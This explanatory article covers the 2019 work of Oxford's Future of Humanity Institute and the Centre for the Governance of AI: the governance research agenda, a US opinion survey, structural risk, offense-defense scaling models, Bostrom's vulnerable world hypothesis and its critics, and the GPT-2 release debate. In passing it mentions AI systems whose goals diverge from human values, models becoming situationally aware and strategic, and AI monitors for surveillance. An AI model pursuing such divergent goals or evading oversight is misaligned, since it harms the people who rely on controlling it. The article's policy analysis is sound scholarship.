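# The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2019

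## The Oxford centre, its research programme and its work in 2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed within FHI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It studied the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2019, researchers at the two bodies put forward ideas including three about dangerous or very profitable technology. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future invention may devastate civilization by default. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe offered a framework for judging when published research helps attackers more than defenders. Under the Windfall Clause, AI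 firms would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

### How the governance group grew

Dafoe's earlier research examined the causes of war, including reputation and honor. In 2017 Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale and only a research associate at FHI. At a conference in Boston that year, run by the effective altruism movement (which looks for the most effective ways to do good), Dafoe argued that superhuman AI in strategically important domains would probably arrive within several decades and could destabilize international politics. The first draft of a research agenda dates from July 2017. The agenda was still unfinished when Dafoe said in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that the group inside FHI had almost a dozen people.

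GovAI's annual report for 2018 gives a stricter count of five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. That year the group began to call itself a "Center", partly to signal how much it meant to grow. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had recently awarded GovAI's host, FHI, £13.3 million, and another $276,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology.

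### The 2018 research agenda

The agenda, *AI Governance*, came out on 27 August 2018. In it, Dafoe (2018) asked readers to imagine that a leading AI lab concludes a big push would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, or how to build the systems safely. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for that situation and for others with stakes as high. The neighboring field of AI safety covers the technical question of how to build the systems, while governance covers the builders and users, and whether they have the incentives, time, training and institutional home to act for everyone's benefit.

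Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. Great powers could stumble or be tempted into nuclear war. Someone could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. Even if the world avoided all three, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value for the power to compete. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms to people other than those who cause them, and concluded that the right institutions are close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them.

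The agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to the work of building a new city.

- The *technical landscape* covers what AI can do, what it needs and when new abilities may arrive. For the city, this is the price and strength of steel. One of its questions is how far outsiders will be able to tell whether an AI system is safe, since any agreement with inspections would depend on that.
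- *AI politics* covers the conflicting aims of firms, governments, publics and researchers, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Here Dafoe asked what conditions could set off an international AI race.
- *AI ideal governance* is the master plan, the arrangements that people would build if they could cooperate. A sample question is which mechanisms could assure powerful states and companies that a proposed global regime is good for them.

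Dafoe deliberately did not rank the questions, and advised researchers to take whichever ones most grabbed them and "start furiously working". The document therefore surveys the questions well but is little help in setting priorities among them. The group's output the following year was correspondingly scattered.

### GovAI in 2019

By the end of 2019 GovAI had 7 core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators. Its main funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, and others included the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. GovAI's 2019 annual report lists a major report, nine academic publications, four opinion pieces and the group's first doctoral thesis, in which Jade Leung traced how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as each matured. Shevlane joined as a researcher. The first GovAI Fellowship, a program to bring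 new people into the field, received over 250 applications and took 5 fellows that summer.

The same report lists Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019 after a year as a working paper. Bostrom directed FHI, GovAI's parent institute, and not GovAI itself, and the report does not explain why it includes the paper. GovAI's annual report for 2018 counts the manuscript among GovAI's own outputs and describes Bostrom's talks and interviews before those of "our other researchers", which suggests that GovAI regarded him as part of the team. The two organisations were not clearly separated in any case, and several publications of the time carried the label "GovAI/FHI Report".

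### What Americans thought about AI

The major report of 2019 was a survey of public opinion by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe. In the short conference version, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they noted that social scientists were only beginning to study what the public thinks of AI. They therefore asked about a broad range of topics, including jobs, trust, international cooperation and long-run risk.

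The polling firm YouGov ran the survey for GovAI between 6 and 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 adults and selected 2,000 of them to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers by factors including respondents' votes in the 2016 presidential election. GovAI registered its analysis plan in advance, which keeps researchers from searching the data until something looks significant.

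Respondents read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis, before saying whether they supported its further development. According to GovAI's chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. Support was much higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than among women (35%). Most respondents (82%) agreed that AI or robots require careful management, and 6% disagreed.

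Respondents trusted university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) most to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and Facebook least. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Some 34% expected it to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", possibly human extinction; 26% expected it to be good. Yet respondents ranked harm from AI within ten years among the less likely and less severe of 15 global risks. Perhaps they expected the damage to come later, or perhaps few had thought about it much, in which case the 54% estimate is not strong evidence either.

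Eight years later, opinion was more negative. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC research center poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. The question differed from the one in 2018, and a person can support a technology and still want it to slow down, so the 64% cannot be compared with the earlier 41%. The list of useful applications may also have raised support in 2018. But Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

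The partisan divide has also reversed. In 2018 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI, with income, education and other traits held constant. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Support for controlling AI has changed less. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, close to the share that wanted AI carefully managed in 2018.

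### Structural risk

Much of the discussion of AI risk at the time divided dangers into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories concern only the last link in a chain of causes, the person or machine closest to the harm. Remedies then target that same person or machine, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools and more reliable engineering.

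Structural risk arises when AI changes the incentives and pressures on decision-makers, without any accident or malicious use. Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the idea with the railways of 1914. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but Europe's train schedules interlocked, so a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war.

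Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that wanted only to protect itself would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. They proposed that such cases can be recognized by checking whether the level of risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, and suggested that it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the avalanche off.

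Structural conditions, such as competition, also affect how AI is built and used. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for an emergency stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They worked under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit, and a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars. Better engineers might have helped, as would weaker pressure. Within a country, legislatures and courts can reduce such pressure through regulation and liability, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did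 and gained a speed advantage by doing so.

The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of bad incentives, so structural risk cannot be a separate category alongside accidents and misuse. GovAI's annual report did present it as a third, "perhaps more important" source of risk, but the article more carefully describes a perspective that complements the other two. The article offers no way to estimate how much of the total risk is structural, and it leaves open how plausible the nuclear scenario is. It does establish the narrower point that a policy covering only bad actors and faulty systems can miss causes that could have been changed.

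### How the offense-defense balance scales

The worry about nuclear first strikes concerns the offense-defense balance, which is, informally, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Scholars had often expressed the balance as a fixed ratio. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. This definition assumes that the ratio holds at every level of investment, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million of defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, dropped the assumption and asked what happens when both sides invest more.

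Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's and *S* the success of the attack. A "contest success function" *F* gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe use this function to measure the balance. They either hold the ratio between the two investments fixed and see how well the attacker does as both grow, or fix a level of success and divide *D* by the smallest *A* that achieves it. Either way, a higher number means an easier attack. If the number rises and then falls as investment grows, they call the pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

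Their invasion model has a front with *N* points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it divides its force *D* evenly, with *D/N* at each point. The attacker picks a few points and fills each one up to a limit *M*, beyond which troops and vehicles get in each other's way. To break through at a point, the attacker must destroy every defender there, losing *B* attackers for each, and any attackers left over get through.

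For their graphs, Garfinkel and Dafoe used ten points, a limit of one unit per point and a loss of two attackers per defender. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets 0.1 units of defenders, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, it attacks two points, meets 0.2 at each and gets 0.6 through at each, or 1.2 in all, so growth has helped the attacker up to this stage. With four units each, only 0.2 gets through at each of four points, a total of 0.8. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, enough to destroy a full unit of attackers. Since no more than one unit fits at any point, the invasion then fails however large the attacking army is.

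The software model works in a similar way. A "zero day" is a vulnerability that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has *N* vulnerabilities and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. Until one side has found them all, the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten vulnerabilities and the attacker and defender each spend one unit of effort, the attacker finds one, which the defender has a 90% chance of having missed, for an average of 0.9 zero days. With five units each, the attacker finds five and the defender has missed half of them, leaving 2.5. With eight each, the attacker finds eight, but the defender has missed only a fifth of them, so the number drops to 1.6.

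| Investment by each side (units) | Invading force that breaks through | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed ratio is also a problem here. To expect one zero day, an attacker needs two units of effort against five units of defensive effort, but ten units against nine.

In both models, early investment lets the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's coverage, and later investment fills them. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost. They suggest that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, Germany's invasion of 1940 might have gone notably better for the defense.

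These results depend on simplifying assumptions. The invasion model assumes that every point on the front is alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle and that losses grow in proportion to the size of the opposing force. It also assumes that the defender cannot guess where the attack will come and that both sides place their forces optimally. The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities in the meantime and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions in an appendix and found that the basic mechanism still held under reasonable changes.

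More generally, they listed four conditions that together suffice for OD-scaling. Full defensive coverage of a point must stop attacks there. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough money. The attacker must be able to find a poorly covered point at some lower level of investment. The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile and every missile that gets past hits the target, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would collide, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker. Defensive drones can hover and coordinate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation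 was plausible for them but far from certain.

In the model, AI tools that find vulnerabilities automatically have the same effect as more investment by both sides, which implies an advantage for attackers at first and for defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe still called the short-term effect ambiguous, because similar tools may find the same bugs, and that overlap helps the defender. The long-term advantage depends on defenders finding most of their vulnerabilities faster than programmers write new ones. The model also counts a vulnerability as harmless once the defender has found it, whereas a real patch protects only the users who install it. The model gives good reason to expect the advantage to shift to defenders, but it can't be used to predict when, because it doesn't show where on the curve a given piece of software sits.

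Garfinkel and Dafoe drew no conclusion about war and peace, because scholars disagree on whether an advantage for offense makes conflict worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which Dafoe co-wrote, supports that caution. In its model of two states that choose how heavily to arm, a strong defensive advantage is best for both. An intermediate balance is worst, because deterrence requires heavy arming and the wars that break out are large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive.

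### What became of the group

At the end of 2020 GovAI was still part of FHI and had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Several contributors to the 2019 work already had jobs elsewhere. Cullen O'Keefe, the Windfall Clause report's lead author, was at OpenAI. Among the report's co-authors, Peter Cihon was at GitHub and Carrick Flynn was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Zwetsloot also worked. Zhang was at Cornell.

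GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Dafoe moved to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Garfinkel took over as GovAI's director. Shevlane also went to DeepMind and later co-founded Mantic, a start-up that builds AI forecasting systems.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. It said the faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is the institute's own account, and it doesn't explain the faculty's motives. Bostrom left the university after the closure.

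## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom asked whether people might one day invent something that devastates civilization by default, and what kind of political order could survive it. He presented the idea at the TED2019 conference, between the 2018 working paper and the November 2019 journal version, according to the University of Oxford's page *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

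The draft and journal versions are very similar, but Bostrom seems to have softened at least one passage. In a forum thread, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a reader of the draft quoted a phrase about "preemptive assassination" of people who seemed likely to destroy a city. In the journal version, Bostrom discusses "preemptive incarceration". The same reader feared that journalists would mistake the paper's vivid sketch of total surveillance for a recommendation.

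### The urn of inventions and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

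Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make a bomb.

In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret. The secret is an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. If the US government then bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, dismissed physicists guess the reason, employees let details slip, and foreign scientists make the discovery independently. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after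 a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries and police the survivors with informants, raids and executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Secrecy fails partly because any one person can break it. If each of 100 physicists independently has a 1% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 physicists it is 95%. Bostrom found that real attempts at scientific self-censorship looked half-hearted and ineffective, though he added that a successful one might leave no public trace.

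It was not obvious in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. Michael Nielsen calculated in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The difficulty of getting fissile material, rather than the cost of the energy, protects cities.

### The hypothesis

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

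- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
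- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than 50% for more than a decade. In 2019, 15% was nearly 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom wanted the threshold to mark damage bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thought a catastrophe short of extinction would be that bad.

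The hypothesis sets no date and covers every technology that people might ever develop. Nielsen concluded that nobody can test it in the usual sense, although evidence can still make it more or less plausible. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain thinly coated with oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire would spread. Nielsen had not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, that civilization could have a long, safe history without learning anything about its vulnerability.

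### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the damage and why. In a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes are the standard example. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do for the world to count as vulnerable. If a five-person team needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

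In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", which is similar to the nuclear scenario that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to illustrate structural risk. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect during the Cold War, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Mutual fear could then have started a war that neither side wanted.

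In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging. No single actor can do much harm, but the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines "worse global warming", in which emissions that would warm the real planet by about 3°C instead warm it by 15 or 20°C. Drivers and farmers would have the same reasons to emit as they have now.

A *Type-0* vulnerability is an accident that comes from bad luck. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. In 1954 scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Fortunately, the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

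Bostrom considers an ignited atmosphere an imperfect example, however, because it could have involved a failure of coordination, as in the first-strike case. Faced with a 1% risk of destroying the world, American leaders might have preferred to wait ten years for better calculations, but gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. His cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter". Even a well-coordinated humanity would have looked at the evidence, judged the experiment worthwhile and been wrong.

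### Slowing technology and changing motives

If the hypothesis is true, civilization could survive by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing far more effectively or governing globally. Bostrom thinks the first two offer little general protection.

A halt to all invention is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because it matters whether the vaccine comes before or after the weapon. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The principle requires some clue to a ball's color before anyone draws it, so he gives the balls in his urn textures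 that hint at their color. The principle gives no lasting protection if destruction still has the advantage over defense once technology is fully mature.

Changing motives helps least against Type-1 threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He does not show the calculation, but a reconstruction is possible. Suppose that the residual contains a million people. It is large enough to trigger any Type-1 vulnerability, by definition, so the number of willing destroyers needed lies between one and a million. Bostrom assumes that this number is spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 100,000 to a million. Halving the residual then prevents only the disasters that need more than 500,000 people. If the range covers *n* orders of magnitude, the share of risk removed is

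log₁₀(2) / n ≈ 0.30 / n

The reduction is 5% for a residual of a million people (*n* = 6) and 10% for a thousand (*n* = 3). Bostrom elsewhere calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million was about 7,700 people in 2019, which gives a reduction of just under 8%. Removing nine-tenths of the residual would cut the risk by only a sixth for a million people and a third for a thousand. These results depend on the even spread. If most black balls needed large numbers of attackers, reducing the residual would achieve much more.

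Persuasion looks more promising for Type-2a threats, because changing the attitudes of a few governments may be enough. Bostrom points out that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that got along as well as Finland and Sweden. For Type-2b threats, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that an *X* below 1% would be enough to tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough to resist gains of up to 2% would avert only the disasters in which the gain lies between 1% and 2%.

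### Preventive policing and global governance

That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which he gives things deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police.

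Bostrom writes that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, a hypothetical future price, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. Covering 7.7 billion people would cost about $1.08 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, world GDP in 2019 was a little under $90 trillion, so the system would have cost about 1.2% of it. The claim holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts world GDP at roughly $130 trillion, making the cost about 0.8%. That measure suits the wages of local monitoring staff better than the prices of cameras and servers, which are much the same everywhere.

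Domestic surveillance does not stop a state that wants to strike first, and it might strengthen that state for war. To prevent such attacks, Bostrom thinks the world needs an institution that can reliably settle the most dangerous disputes and enforce the result. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe described this as a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity. It could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation, and they did not say which would be best. A pathogen that anyone could make would call for both surveillance and such an institution, because a single state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

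Bostrom says the two together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. The strange-matter accident is the obvious exception, since by definition a coordinated world would have approved the experiment.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before acting. The superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, although he acknowledges that countries did agree to protect the ozone layer. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might turn a newly published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody activated it.

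Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that it provides one reason in favor of mass surveillance and world government, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not conclude that either is justified on balance, and he leaves most of the reasons against them outside the paper. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having DNA made to order by a small number of closely monitored companies.

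### AI in the argument

AI is a small part of the 2019 paper. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might create a Type-2a vulnerability, and notes that AI, drones and better sensors already threaten the nuclear deterrents of states with small arsenals. In a note, he describes a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. AI also makes the Panopticon affordable, since human workers could not watch billions of video feeds. An AI police force might allow a ruler to kill much of the population without fearing a revolt.

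In all these cases, people or states use the AI. Bostrom said in *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, a Gulan Media interview online by February 2026, that the most advanced AI models were starting to become situationally aware and capable of strategic thinking. The 2019 definition doesn't fit such systems well because it assumes a "recognizably human" range of motives.

### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

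The economist Robin Hanson responded to the working paper almost at once in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had often heard that guns, germs and computer hacking were making small groups more destructive, but had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

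A reader of Hanson's blog replied that thieves don't pay the cost of building the weapons they steal. More generally, the hypothesis doesn't predict a trend. In the easy-nukes story, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have looked flat until the week of the discovery. The lack of a trend is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it does count against the claim that the danger is already visibly growing.

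Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules made for extreme cases tend to work badly in general. Bostrom can reply that ordinary law improves by trial and error, and civilization may not survive the first error. But stronger government could also lead to extreme outcomes, such as a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow, and Hanson complained that Bostrom looked for its new benefits without looking equally hard for new harms. Bostrom's disclaimers concede most of this. The paper can't show that the world needs more government until someone has examined those harms as carefully as the benefits.

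### Could surveillance create the danger?

Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argued that repression adds people to the apocalyptic residual. He named the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slides into totalitarianism, it could radicalize more people, which would increase the danger and so the demand for surveillance. Ćirković proposed resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people instead.

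His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate how many people repression radicalizes. His argument also fits poorly with Bostrom's arithmetic. If halving the residual removes only 5% to 10% of the Type-1 risk, doubling it should add about as little, so neither the vicious circle nor the deradicalization would make much difference. The concern is stronger where the danger comes from governments, because a totalitarian state with terrible weapons is one of the few actors that matter.

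Bostrom's best answer to the risk of totalitarianism is that a careful surveillance system, built in calm times, might forestall a worse one that frightened governments would build after an attack. Ćirković defended Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism, arguing that Bostrom proposes such measures only in proportion to the threat. Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", in which the system operates only if several independent parties consent, and officials see only the information they need.

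Nielsen took up a similar idea under the name "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty, and was encouraged that few past surveillance systems had been designed with outside oversight. More recently, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggested using AI monitors and wiping their memories. This would prevent the monitors from building up files on everyone, but not the greater danger of a government changing what they look for.

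### Looking into the urn, or defending against what comes out

Ćirković also proposed finding the black balls before anyone draws them. He argued that technologies build on one another, so experts could map them as a branching tree and mark the dangerous branches. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that most future developments may be ones nobody has imagined yet. A good map would also be a serious information hazard, because it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look.

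Defense may be a more promising alternative. In the forum thread on Bostrom's paper, another reader suggested that some white balls, or beneficial technologies, make the balls still in the urn less dangerous, as a century of medical progress has done for pandemics. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted this approach as "d/acc", which emphasizes defensive technology. Nielsen thought it would be hard to fund, because everyone benefits from safety whether or not they contribute, so markets supply too little of it. He suggested taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

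The disagreement continued in 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* was pessimistic about defense because it would have to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction, though the paper acknowledged that defensive technology could avoid some risks. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one participant pointed out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, since giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. The comparison is less helpful for the apocalyptic residual, whom the threat of arrest does not deter, but it does suggest that defense will reduce the need for policing without eliminating it.

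### Fragility without a black ball

By December 2018 David Manheim had drafted a different kind of challenge, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*. In the finished version, *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that civilization could collapse even if the urn held no black balls, because harmless inventions accumulate and come to depend on one another until a shock to one brings down the rest. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, but a modern farm may also need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and many farms depend on the same ones.

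If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the probability that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system breaks when any one of its components fails, and each component has an independent 1% chance of failing, a system with ten components has a 9.6% chance of breaking. With a hundred components, the chance is 63%. Real systems have backups, and Manheim acknowledged that engineers have made computer networks robust by design. But engineers design for the faults they expect, and competition rewards efficiency over spare capacity.

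Manheim listed the assumptions that the hypothesis depends on. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency, resources must not become so abundant that robustness is easy to achieve, and weak points must remain hard to find. It is unclear how long the last assumption will hold, since better analysis could expose weak points as well as add complexity. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, have since studied such dangers in terms of complex systems and tipping points.

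Bostrom could count much of this as a Type-2b vulnerability, in which each firm saves a little by cutting its reserves and everyone bears the combined risk. A global authority could then require firms to keep backups. But Manheim called some of his conclusions exactly contrary to Bostrom's, and the two remedies do conflict. Fragile systems become safer when their parts can fail separately, whereas a world government, as Bostrom himself warned, would be a single point of failure.

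## Whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI faced a milder version of the choice that Bostrom gave to Szilard. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model, the training code and the data, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, abuse or spam. It published a paper and a much smaller model instead.

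OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker before the public. OpenAI conceded that some other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit who would do so at first and to gain time for discussion. GovAI's Dafoe commented on a draft of the announcement, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote it, worked with both GovAI and OpenAI.

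### The dispute over GPT-2

Academic researchers were mostly hostile, Howard reported a day later in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others took the danger seriously and thought it was a reason to publish.

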